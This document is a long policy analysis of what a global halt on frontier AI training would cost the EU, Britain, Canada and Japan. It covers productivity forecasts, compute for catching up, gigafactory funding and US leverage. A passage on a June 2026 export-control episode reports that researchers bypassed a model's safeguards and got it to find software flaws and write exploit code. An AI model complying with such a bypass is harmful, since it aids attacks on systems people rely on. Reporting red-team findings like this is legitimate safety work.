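### How much existing models could still deliver

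Studies of past adoption measure only what firms gain from the AI they already have. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, an EIB working paper covering more than 12,000 firms, finds that adopting AI raises a European company's labour productivity by 4 per cent. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because successful companies may be more likely to buy AI. The paper therefore uses adoption rates among similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt it. A particular European company's success can't cause American adoption, so this method comes closer to measuring AI's own effect.

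If the third of EU firms that do not yet use generative AI gained 4 per cent each, EU productivity would rise by about 1.3 per cent without any new models. That is more than a third of the 3 to 4 per cent that Vujčić's estimate implies over ten years. The calculation is rough and probably overstates late adopters' gains, since *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) finds the gains mostly in medium-sized and large firms, and many of the remaining firms are small. But it also leaves out what current users could gain by using AI more widely.

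Reported time savings suggest a larger unrealised gain. More than half of euro-area workers use AI in their jobs, and the typical user reports saving about three hours a week, or 7.7 per cent of working time, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. Across all workers, that comes to about 4 per cent of working time. If employers turned all of that time into extra output, they would already have roughly the gain that Vujčić expects over a decade.

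Lane's *AI and the euro area economy* describes the overall effect on productivity so far as limited and uncertain. Some workers probably overestimate the time they save, and saved time adds to output only if people do something useful with it. Firms may need to reorganise work first, which often takes years. At the ECB, the largest gains came from tools that staff had designed for particular tasks using their own expertise, rather than from general assistants. The bank could keep building such tools during a halt.

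*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) finds the strongest links with productivity for image recognition and process automation. Its fixed-effects regression compares changes over time, which removes lasting differences between, say, Danish and Romanian firms, but it can't rule out that growth leads companies to buy more AI. Many image-recognition systems in factories and hospitals are narrow applications, which MIRI's draft would allow companies to keep developing.

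The reasons companies give for not using AI also suggest that better models would help only partly. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that the main reasons are a lack of expertise, worries about data privacy and legal uncertainty. A more capable model could make up for some missing expertise but would not resolve the legal uncertainty. However, Georgarakos and colleagues' survey also points to the time workers spend checking and correcting AI's answers. More reliable models would reduce that work, so some users who see little benefit today may need the improvement that a halt would prevent.

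In the first few years of a halt, existing models could plausibly deliver at least half of the gains in the ECB's forecast. The share would then fall, because companies that had already reorganised their work around those models would have less left to gain from them.

### A two-year halt in the EU

Suppose the EU's GDP is 19 trillion euros and AI adds 0.35 percentage points a year to its growth, the middle of Vujčić's range. If half of that gain depends on new models, a halt lowers growth by 0.175 points a year. Income is about 33 billion euros lower in the first year and 67 billion lower in the second, a total of 100 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, without subtracting what the EU would have paid abroad for the new models.

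| Share of the yearly gain that needs new models | Income lost in the second year | Income lost over both years |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.2% of GDP, €33bn | 0.3% of a year's GDP, €50bn |
| Half | 0.35% of GDP, €67bn | 0.5% of a year's GDP, €100bn |
| Three quarters | 0.5% of GDP, €100bn | 0.8% of a year's GDP, €150bn |

Users could therefore lose more than suppliers. In the middle case, users' loss in the second year is larger than ASML's total sales, and more than three times the direct loss if a halt cut those sales in half.

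The same method gives a rough figure for each of the other three economies. If half of the gain needs new models, income in the second year of a halt is lower by one year's gain from AI. With Scarpetta's range of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, that would be about 6 to 17 billion pounds in the UK, 8 to 25 billion US dollars in Japan, and 6 to 19 billion Canadian dollars in Canada, where GDP is roughly 3.2 trillion. The UK's loss may be near the top of its range because the country has many office-based service firms. In the EU, 62 per cent of information and communication businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 17 per cent of manufacturers, according to Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026).

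The loss would continue after the halt ended. If growth returned to its old rate, the EU in the middle case would stay 67 billion euros a year poorer than it would have been, or 670 billion over the next ten years. If the labs quickly made up for lost time, the gap would close. A pause in training alone might allow them to catch up, since researchers could prepare better methods in the meantime. MIRI's draft would make catching up much harder by also restricting research and the production of new chips.

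The calculation also assumes that firms would have started using new models immediately. If adoption would have taken three years, most of the loss would come after the halt ended, so a government that saw no slowdown during the halt could easily conclude that the halt had cost nothing.

### If growth were very fast

Losses of this size would be bearable, but they come from forecasts in which AI changes the economy about as much as earlier technologies did. Writers who predict that followers will become vassals or protectorates expect a much larger change.

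If AI raised the EU's growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, the rate that Leicht's comparison used for the United States, an income of 100 would rise to 121 in two years without a halt. If half of the extra 8 percentage points depended on new models, a halt would cut growth to 6 per cent, and income would reach about 112.

| Share of the yearly gain that needs new models | Income lost in the second year | Income lost over both years |
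|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 4.4% of today's GDP, €0.8tn | 6.4% of today's GDP, €1.2tn |
| Half | 8.6% of today's GDP, €1.6tn | 12.6% of today's GDP, €2.4tn |
| Three quarters | 12.8% of today's GDP, €2.4tn | 18.8% of today's GDP, €3.6tn |

The bottom row is the most realistic here. Existing models might raise productivity by a few per cent as they spread, but the European data contain no evidence that they could produce growth of 10 per cent a year. In the scenario where AI helps the economy most, most of its benefits would come from models that labs have not yet trained.

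The argument that middle powers would lose little from a halt has a serious problem. Its third premise is that continued development would leave these countries far behind, which is most alarming if AI is extremely powerful. But the more powerful AI is, the more its users would lose in a halt. Anyone who uses the ECB's modest forecasts to show that Europeans would lose little, and *Europe 2031* to show that falling behind would be a disaster, has to explain why Europeans would gain so little from such a powerful technology.

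One explanation would be that foreign labs take nearly all the gains. Forecasts based on time saved usually leave out what users pay for the model, so those fees still have to be subtracted. GDP already excludes what firms pay for imported services, so subtracting the fees from a GDP forecast would count them twice. In the middle row, if 30 per cent of the gain went abroad, the EU would still lose about 6 per cent of today's GDP in the second year. To keep the loss below 1 per cent, about 88 per cent would have to go abroad. Euro-area residents already pay nearly 250 billion euros a year in royalties, but labs could keep that much of the value only in a far more one-sided market than today's. If Saa-Requejo is right that competition is turning AI into a cheap commodity, their share would be much lower.

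A halt would also cost middle powers less if Washington would have kept the best models for American firms anyway. But even if rationing halved Europe's supply, as in *Europe 2031*, Europe would keep more than half of the benefit, because firms would give up their least valuable uses first. In the middle row, a halt would still cost Europe over 4 per cent of today's GDP.

A halt might also prevent heavy losses among workers. EconoTimes' *Lane Says AI Spending Supports Euro-Area Growth as Productivity Effects Remain Uncertain* (2026) describes an ECB scenario with higher output but fewer IT jobs. Very fast growth could put many more people out of work. In the earlier example, five million workers lost half their pay, a total of 100 billion euros a year. Preventing that damage would offset the second-year loss from a halt even in the worst row of the modest forecast, but only about a sixteenth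 of the 1.6 trillion euros in the middle row of the fast one. For the EU as a whole to gain from a halt in that row, growth would have to halve the pay of about 80 million people. A government could instead let growth continue and compensate the losers, provided it could tax enough of the gains, but Leicht doubts that a country without its own labs could.

The best way to reconcile a low-cost halt with high stakes is to distinguish AI's effect on income from its effect on power. A model could give one state a decisive advantage in cyber attacks or weapons design before it did much for accountants and car factories. Middle powers would then have much to fear from continued development and little income to lose by stopping it. This is possible, particularly in the next few years, but the case for a halt would then rest on security. The situation would also be temporary, since a technology that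 produced better plans than a rival's military planners would probably become very useful to businesses as well.

### Health, science and cyber defence

GDP misses much of what better models could do for public services. Statisticians often value the work of public hospitals and schools largely by what it costs, because it has no market price. If a hospital uses a better model to find more tumours with the same staff and budget, patients live longer but measured output may hardly change.

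Suppose new models would have helped researchers develop a treatment that prevents 20,000 deaths a year in the EU, and a halt delays it by two years. An additional 40,000 people would die during the delay. If each would otherwise have lived ten more years, and a year of life is worth 100,000 euros, the loss is 40 billion euros. Most of it would not appear in GDP, because many of the patients would have been retired. In the modest forecast, delaying this one treatment would add 40 per cent to the two-year loss in the middle row.

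Work on narrow medical AI could continue during a halt, so not every treatment would be delayed. Systems that predict the shape of proteins, for example, have already helped biologists without being general-purpose models. A halt would hold back discoveries that need a general model, such as one that can read thousands of papers and plan the next experiment. Any estimate of how many there would be is guesswork. Clinical trials take years, so even a short halt in the 2020s might delay treatments that patients would have received in the 2030s.

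Lane expects AI to have its greatest effect if it speeds up innovation, because faster innovation could raise growth for as long as it lasted. Suppose better office software raises income by 4 per cent once, while faster research adds 0.4 percentage points to growth every year. After ten years the two gains are about equal, but after thirty the gain from research is more than three times as large. Europe would also lose from a halt to research elsewhere. Only about 3 per cent of euro-area patents relate to AI, compared with 9 per cent in the United States, but European patients take American medicines and European factories buy American machines.

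Cyber defence is different because attackers use the same models. A worldwide halt would keep better models from criminals as well as from hospitals and banks. Defenders could keep using existing models to find and repair weaknesses, leaving fewer for attackers with similar models to exploit. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos mainly to American organisations, so European defenders can't count on getting a new model before criminals have something comparable. A halt could leave them safer if they would otherwise have received better models late.

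All four would be worse off if a hostile government trained a better model in secret while everyone else obeyed the agreement. Infobae reports that 8 per cent of EU firms in the EIB's 2026 survey said they had suffered a major cybersecurity incident, so existing tools already do considerable damage. A halt could therefore raise or lower the cost of cyber attacks, depending on how well inspectors could detect secret training and how early their defenders would otherwise have received new models.

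## Whether a halt would give them time to catch up

Governments that want frontier models of their own might accept lower income for a few years if a halt let them catch up. But a halt closes the gap only if the followers keep improving while the leaders can't. Most proposals would either let both sides go on buying chips or stop both from training.

### What catching up takes

To train a frontier model, a country needs chips, electricity, capital, skilled researchers and good methods. Chips are Europe's most obvious weakness. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said in December 2025 that the EU could not yet design or make such chips and would buy them abroad, according to Orru's *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'Europe mise gros sur ses futures gigafactories d'IA* reports that all the known bids to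 build AI gigafactories rely on Nvidia.

How quickly they can build also matters. Finke reports that the quickest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site calls for twelve. The EU gives its gigafactories up to eighteen months, after a selection process that has already taken longer than that.

A ban on large training runs would leave the American labs with their chips, power contracts, money and staff. Unless the agreement also restricted research, they could keep improving their methods. The gap in computing power could grow while the gap between models stayed the same, and the labs with the most chips would have the advantage when the halt ended.

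### Three designs compared

If training stopped but companies could still buy chips, American firms would probably buy fewer than in a race, since they would need them only for research and for running existing models. The US has 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and the EU has 5 per cent. If the US increased its compute by half during the halt and the EU doubled its own, then, counting today's world total as 100 units, the US would go from 72 units to 108 and the EU from 5 to 10. The American lead would shrink from about 14 times the EU's compute to about 11 times, but the gap would grow from 67 units to 98.

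Whether a follower's models could catch up depends on the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a country with enough chips could train models as large as anyone else's new ones, and Finke expects it to be on roughly equal footing with the leaders. But the leaders could still use the larger models they had trained before the agreement, so the follower would need better methods to match those. Under MIRI's much lower cap, it could not come close to matching them. Finke also warns that developers who were confident of a fixed end date would use the time to prepare, and the leaders would have more chips to prepare with.

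If a halt also controlled chips, as MIRI's draft would, the gap in computing power would stay roughly as it is unless the United States and China chose to let others narrow it. The gap between models would hold as well. Scher and colleagues intend this, because they see the catching up that builders hope for as a way for the treaty to fail. They estimate that if the United States and China stopped alone, the next closest developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years, so they want every country bound.

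MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop Mistral's largest training runs, including Large 4 and probably Large 3. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed earlier for Jupiter, that cluster would reach the limit in about ten days, and Mistral's new 13,800-chip site south of Paris would reach it in about two. To stay within the limit, Mistral could train a model with as many active parameters as Large 4 on only about 3 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount used to train leading models.

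In the third design, American labs slow down while Washington keeps its export controls. The result depends on whether those controls limit what allies can buy. Suppose a European lab trains with an eighth of the leader's compute, and the Americans agree to no more than double their largest runs each year. If the European lab's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the long-run trend, it catches up in about three years. If Washington rations chips and the lab's compute can grow only 1.5-fold a year, the leader's advantage widens from 8 times to 19 times over the same three years.

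The EU can buy American chips for now. After a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. But Washington has already restricted foreign access to advanced models, and an administration that had just slowed American labs would have another reason to keep foreign labs from overtaking them.

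| Design | Gap in computing power | Gap in model capability |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops, chip purchases continue | Narrows slightly as a ratio if American firms buy less, but widens in absolute terms | Holds under MIRI's cap; can narrow under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Training stops, chips under control | Holds | Holds |
| American labs slow down, export controls stay | Can narrow if allies can buy freely; widens if Washington rations chips | Follows the gap in computing power |

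The designs that most reduce the danger from AI therefore do least for countries that want to catch up.

### Europe's gigafactories

The EU has a network of 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. Von der Leyen described all 19 as established in November, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026), though Virkkunen has said that some are still under construction. None was meant to match an American lab's largest sites.

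The gigafactories are the more ambitious plan. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a programme to raise 200 billion euros for AI, with a fund of 20 billion for gigafactories (original figures from European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). By June companies had sent in 76 expressions of interest, nominally worth 230 billion euros. The formal call for bids was due that December but opened on 30 July 2026.

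The EU's call for AI gigafactories covers up to seven sites. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four medium sites would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones at least 100,000 each. The headline funding figure is about 30 billion euros, with up to 10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least 20 billion from private investors.

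The EU's half of the public money is 5 billion euros, but it has committed only 1 billion. The other 4 billion depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which member states still disagree about, according to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Participating governments must at least match the EU's money, which would bring the firm public total to about 2 billion.

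The public money doesn't pay for construction either. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU and governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, so investors have to finance the building first. The EU's purchases can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. If a site costs 5 billion euros, including 3 billion for equipment, and its government matches the EU's share, public buyers contribute at most about 1 billion, a fifth of the total.

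The deadline for bids moved from 12 November to 3 December, and is now 30 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the medium ones. The deadline for medium sites moved because governments needed more time to find their share in their national budgets, according to the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the European supercomputing body that runs the competition. Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have left a German consortium that was preparing a bid, according to a newspaper report relayed by Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*.

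Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and hopes that projects can start around the end of 2027, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. If a site then took the full eighteen months, it would open in mid-2029. A two-year halt that began in January 2027 would end before Europe could use the new machines to catch up.

Even if seven sites were built on schedule, they would leave Europe far short of its target. The EU wants to triple its share of the world's AI computing to 15 per cent by 2030, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). AION, a French group that includes the telecoms companies Iliad and Orange, plans a 200-megawatt site with computing power equal to 288,000 H100 chips. Seven such sites would draw 1.4 gigawatts, while *Europe 2031* estimates that a 15 per cent share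 would be about 55 gigawatts in 2031.

The Commission seems to accept that it needs far more money. In Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen put the investment required for "tech sovereignty" at 500 billion euros or more, almost seventeen times the gigafactory package. The investment would cover chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models. The money would come from private investors and the next EU budget, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The figure is only an estimate of need so far, and the Commission has yet to propose how to finance it. EU leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times.

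### Britain, Canada and Japan

The British government promised in January 2025 to expand its AI Research Resource, a public network of AI computers, twentyfold by 2030. The network's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Twenty times that is about 110,000, so Britain is aiming for roughly the capacity of one large gigafactory. That would support serious research and perhaps a single national model.

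Canada's programme is smaller. Its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, launched in December 2024, provides up to 2 billion Canadian dollars. Half is for public supercomputers, and the rest is to help companies build data centres or pay for computing time. The whole sum, about 1.2 billion euros, would cover between a quarter and a third of the cost of one European gigafactory. Canada would almost certainly need partners to train at the frontier, with or without a halt.

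Japan has promised the most public support. In November 2024 its government announced at least 10 trillion yen (about 63 billion dollars at recent exchange rates) for chips and AI by the 2030 financial year. That is several times what European governments have offered for gigafactories, though the sums aren't comparable because Japan's includes loan guarantees and support for chip factories. Part of the money goes to Rapidus, which aims to make leading-edge chips in Hokkaido. A halt that let Rapidus continue could help Japan reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. MIRI's draft would require the factory to be monitored or closed.

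### Thirty billion euros and a year of American spending

Europe's whole package of 30 billion euros is worth about 34 billion dollars at the July exchange rate in BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The largest American technology companies planned to spend more than 600 billion dollars on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the whole package about every three weeks, and the equivalent of its 2 billion euros of firm public money in less than a day and a half.

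Europe would also spread its package over several years. If it took five, it would spend less than 7 billion dollars a year, and the American companies spend almost 90 times that. Even if a halt stopped all American investment in data centres, which no proposal guarantees, and Europe managed to invest 100 billion euros a year, it would need more than five years to match what the American companies spent in 2026.

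This comparison is somewhat unfair to Europe. Much American spending goes on ordinary cloud services, and some of it pays for data centres in Europe. Europe also has private projects outside the gigafactory programme. SoftBank alone has announced up to 75 billion euros for data centres in France, according to Clubic, which is two and a half times the gigafactory total. Even after any plausible correction for these factors, the gap would still be too large to close in two years.

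But a follower doesn't need as much computing power as the leaders to match one of their models. American companies use most of their chips to serve customers, run experiments and train the next model. If frontier training stopped, Europe would need enough computing power for one successful training run, plus the experiments to prepare for it.

### How better methods would lower the bar

If researchers can keep improving their methods, the compute needed to match the best model from before the halt falls each year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall, from work published in 2024. Nobody knows whether that rate would continue during a halt, so the table also shows a slower and a faster one. The table assumes that the best model at the start of the halt took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and that chips run at the same speed and efficiency as in the Large 3 estimate.

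| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Training time on Mistral's 13,800 chips | Training time on a site of AION's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.7 years | 100 days |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 17 months | 25 days |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 months | 11 days |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2 months | 3 days |

The times for Mistral are probably too long, since its newest chips should be faster than an H100. With two years of threefold progress, one of Mistral's existing sites could match the old frontier in well under a year, and a single gigafactory could do it in weeks. This is the best evidence that time would help, and it agrees with MIRI's guess that the next closest developer needs a couple of years.

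A country trying to catch up would still need permission to train. If training efficiency tripled every year, it could match the old frontier under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP after slightly more than two years. Under the 10²⁴ cap in MIRI's draft, that would take more than six years, even without the draft's restrictions on research.

Better methods would help the leaders too. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years an American lab training at a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could build a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. A European lab with the same methods and a gigafactory could roughly match it. But labs keep many of their methods secret. If the European lab learned of each improvement a year late, the same training run would give it only a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, a third as much.

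Researchers would then matter more than money. One breakthrough can achieve as much as years of routine work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. A laboratory in Paris, Toronto or Tokyo could make the next breakthrough, though the American labs have more chips to test ideas on and would presumably keep looking.

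### Whether anyone would still pay

A halt might also take away the money and urgency that catching up requires. Investors build data centres because they expect demand for AI to keep growing, and governments spend because they fear being left behind. Leicht told a conference in May that American companies are happy to make very large, arguably speculative investments, whereas European projects rely more on public money and cautious investors (reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race*, 2026). If better models stopped coming, the cautious investors would probably leave first.

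Investors already have doubts. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's interviews, reports that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Industry experts put training at about 30 per cent of current demand and the use of finished models at 70 per cent, yet the tender requires an even split. If a site expected yearly revenue of 1 billion euros, 30 per cent of it from training, and had yearly costs of 800 million, losing the training revenue in a halt would turn a profit of 200 million into a loss of 100 million. Wider use of existing models could make up for this, but investors would have to expect that increase before they built anything.

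The AI race has done little so far to speed up Europe's public programme. Construction of the gigafactories has not begun nearly two years after von der Leyen announced them, so a halt could hardly slow them much further. Private projects are the part of Europe's effort that works, and they have moved faster. Mistral borrowed almost 1 billion euros from seven banks for its new site without waiting for the EU. A halt would put these private projects most at risk.

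A halt would also have some advantages for them. If American labs stopped training, Nvidia would have more chips to sell to everyone else, perhaps at lower prices. If the halt had a known end date, investors would also have a reason to keep building for when training resumed. Both advantages depend on chip sales continuing, and American companies, which have far more cash, could benefit from them too.

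Governments could pay for the sites in place of the missing investors. To keep the gigafactory plan at 30 billion euros without private money, the EU and its member states would have to triple their maximum offer. Some member states have just asked for almost three more months to find their share of the first instalment.

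## What support would cost them and what it could achieve

A country loses income from a halt only if the halt happens, but it bears the losses from campaigning for one straight away, even if the campaign fails. In the inequality given earlier, q × (B − C) > S, C is the income lost in a halt and S is what a country loses by supporting one. The argument that middle powers would lose little covers only C. S could easily be larger than C for countries that sell to the United States, buy its technology and rely on its armed forces.

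How much supporting a halt would hurt the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan depends mainly on the American government. If it wanted a halt, they could support one without harm to themselves and might even earn some goodwill. If it objected, they would suffer more the harder they pressed, and an export ban would hurt them much more than a speech.

### What Washington could use against them

American companies supply roughly 70 per cent of Europe's cloud computing, the rented servers that run software for firms and public bodies. Many customers also get their AI models through these companies. Anthropic, for example, sells through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. The United States buys about a fifth of the EU's and Japan's goods exports and around 70 per cent of Canada's. It has promised to defend almost all of these countries, through NATO or a separate treaty with Japan, and Britain's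 nuclear submarines carry American-built missiles.

Washington has used trade to punish technology policies that matter much less to it than frontier AI. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The first payments would have cost American firms about 2 billion US dollars. That December the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies, including SAP and Mistral, with fees and restrictions over the EU's rules for technology firms.

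Canada has the most to fear from US retaliation. Its companies sell roughly 550 billion Canadian dollars' worth of goods to the United States each year. If retaliation cut those sales by 5 per cent, and a third of the lost revenue would have paid for imported parts, Canada would lose about 18 billion dollars a year, even if no halt ever came about. That is close to the top of the range given earlier for the second year of a halt.

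If Canada's support raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point, and retaliation lasted a year, the halt would have to be worth more than 1.8 trillion dollars to Canada, over half its yearly GDP, to justify that support. If the chance of such retaliation were only one in ten, 180 billion would be enough. A government that believed in a 10 per cent risk of human extinction would value a halt above either amount, while one that thought of AI mainly as an economic matter would probably value it below both.

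### The loss of access in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department sent the order in a private letter, which required US permission before any foreigner got access. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier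 model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for all customers, Americans as well as Europeans. Its older models stayed available. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5, some of them to scan power, water, health and telecoms systems for weaknesses. France, Germany, Italy and Japan were among the countries affected. Clubic also reports, without giving a source, that Washington refused the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, an exemption.

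The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same. Anthropic has a commercial interest in defending its product, though it also says government testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

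The US government eased the order for American organisations first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. At the end of June, Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

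The settlement gave the US government more say over later models. Anthropic promised to let American officials test its most capable models before release, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model only to partners the administration had approved.

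For those nineteen days, the world lost Anthropic's newest models and kept the older ones, much as it would in a halt. The episode is much better evidence of who controls access to the models than of what a halt would cost. Most customers had had Fable 5 for only three days, so few can have reorganised their work around it, which makes the episode almost useless for estimating that cost.

### An argument for limits and for closer ties

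Supporters of limits can point out that Europe had no say in an order that applied to European hospitals and banks. A worldwide halt would also bind American firms, whereas the June order was meant to leave them with a tool their foreign competitors couldn't use. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, objected to this, saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The episode also showed that a government can cut off the whole world's access to a frontier model in an evening. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models.

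However, stopping a release is much easier than stopping a training run. Anthropic still had the model and could have gone on improving it. And the order worked because Anthropic is an American company that obeys American law, so it is little evidence that Washington could be sure of stopping a laboratory in China.

People who want closer ties with Washington can cite the same facts. If American officials decide who gets the best models, a government has good reason to stay on good terms with them. At the G7 summit in Évian a few days after the order, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. A country campaigning to stop American labs would be a poor candidate. But a trusted partner could also lose access, since Clubic notes that Washington would define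 the status and could revoke it on its own.

Few of the Europeans who reacted asked for a halt. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger in frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He asked for access and promised more money for French AI in case he didn't get it. Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged quick adoption of measures to reduce its dependence, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The Commission had proposed laws on cloud services and chips for that purpose at the start of June, before the order, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas*. The episode therefore strengthened an existing policy.

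Researchers were similarly divided. In statements quoted by The Decoder, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable. Röttger preferred contracts for access, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warned that firms that can't work without strong AI would suffer badly if a diplomatic dispute cut off their access. A campaign for a halt carries the same risk, because Washington could respond by cutting off access, which would do more harm with every year of adoption.

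### Chip-making equipment

The Netherlands and Japan have the most leverage. Chipmakers have no substitute for ASML's most advanced machines, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that coats silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for use in those machines. If both governments banned exports of this equipment, chipmakers would struggle to add capacity anywhere in the world.

But factories that already have the machines would carry on. If annual sales of AI computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the latest year's sales account for about 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold. If sales then stayed at that level, the world total would still rise to 2.2 times its present size in two years, compared with about six times on the old trend. Better chip designs would raise it further, so an export ban would be closer to a slowdown than a halt.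 Refusing to service existing machines would take effect sooner, but it would also stop the production of chips for phones, cars and hospital scanners.

The Dutch would put at risk ASML, whose sales equal nearly 4 per cent of their GDP, and Washington could cut the company off from its American suppliers. Much of the damage would fall on Taiwan and South Korea, which have most of the world's advanced chip factories. South Korea is among the countries a coalition of middle powers would most want as a member.

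Both governments have used this power before, against China and at Washington's urging. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. In 2023 it restricted some older ones too, and Japan put controls on 23 types of equipment. These cases show that the two governments can act together and will accept some lost sales, but they had American support, which they would not have if they tried to restrain American labs.

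### The EU's powers over general-purpose AI

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort it can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A lab with sales of 50 billion euros could be fined up to 1.5 billion euros.

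The Commission's powers could make labs test more carefully and report accidents, at least for models they want to sell in the EU. These powers don't allow the Commission to forbid a training run in California. A lab could respond to a strict order by selling its newest model everywhere except the EU.

The effect on Europe would then be roughly the same as that of Washington's action in June, except that American firms would still be using the model. In the earlier example, the German machine maker lost 10 million euros a year if nobody had a new model, and 40 million if only its American rival had it. Taking a model off the European market would therefore cost that firm four times as much as a worldwide halt, even before any American tariffs.

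No fine or recall under these powers is publicly known. The Act may be more useful as a model for others. The Brussels Times points out that the Act already provides for the evaluations, incident reports and capability thresholds that Amodei has asked for, but that neither the American nor the Chinese government is willing to use it. If an American government decided to regulate the labs, European officials could offer their experience.

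### Testing and verification

Middle powers could also help test models and develop ways to check compliance with an agreement. This would give Washington hardly any reason to retaliate. A team of 200 specialists at 250,000 euros each would cost 50 million euros a year, about a six-hundredth of the EU's gigafactory package.

Britain already tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic, the institute worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release. Such work can find flaws while there is still time to fix them, but it didn't protect Britain in June, when British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. The institute also has no veto, because the labs cooperate voluntarily.

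Verification matters more for a halt. The United States and China would each suspect the other of training in secret, and neither would readily trust the other's inspectors. Engineers in Europe, Canada or Japan could develop ways to locate chips and recognise a large training run without reading a company's code, and their governments could provide neutral staff for inspections.

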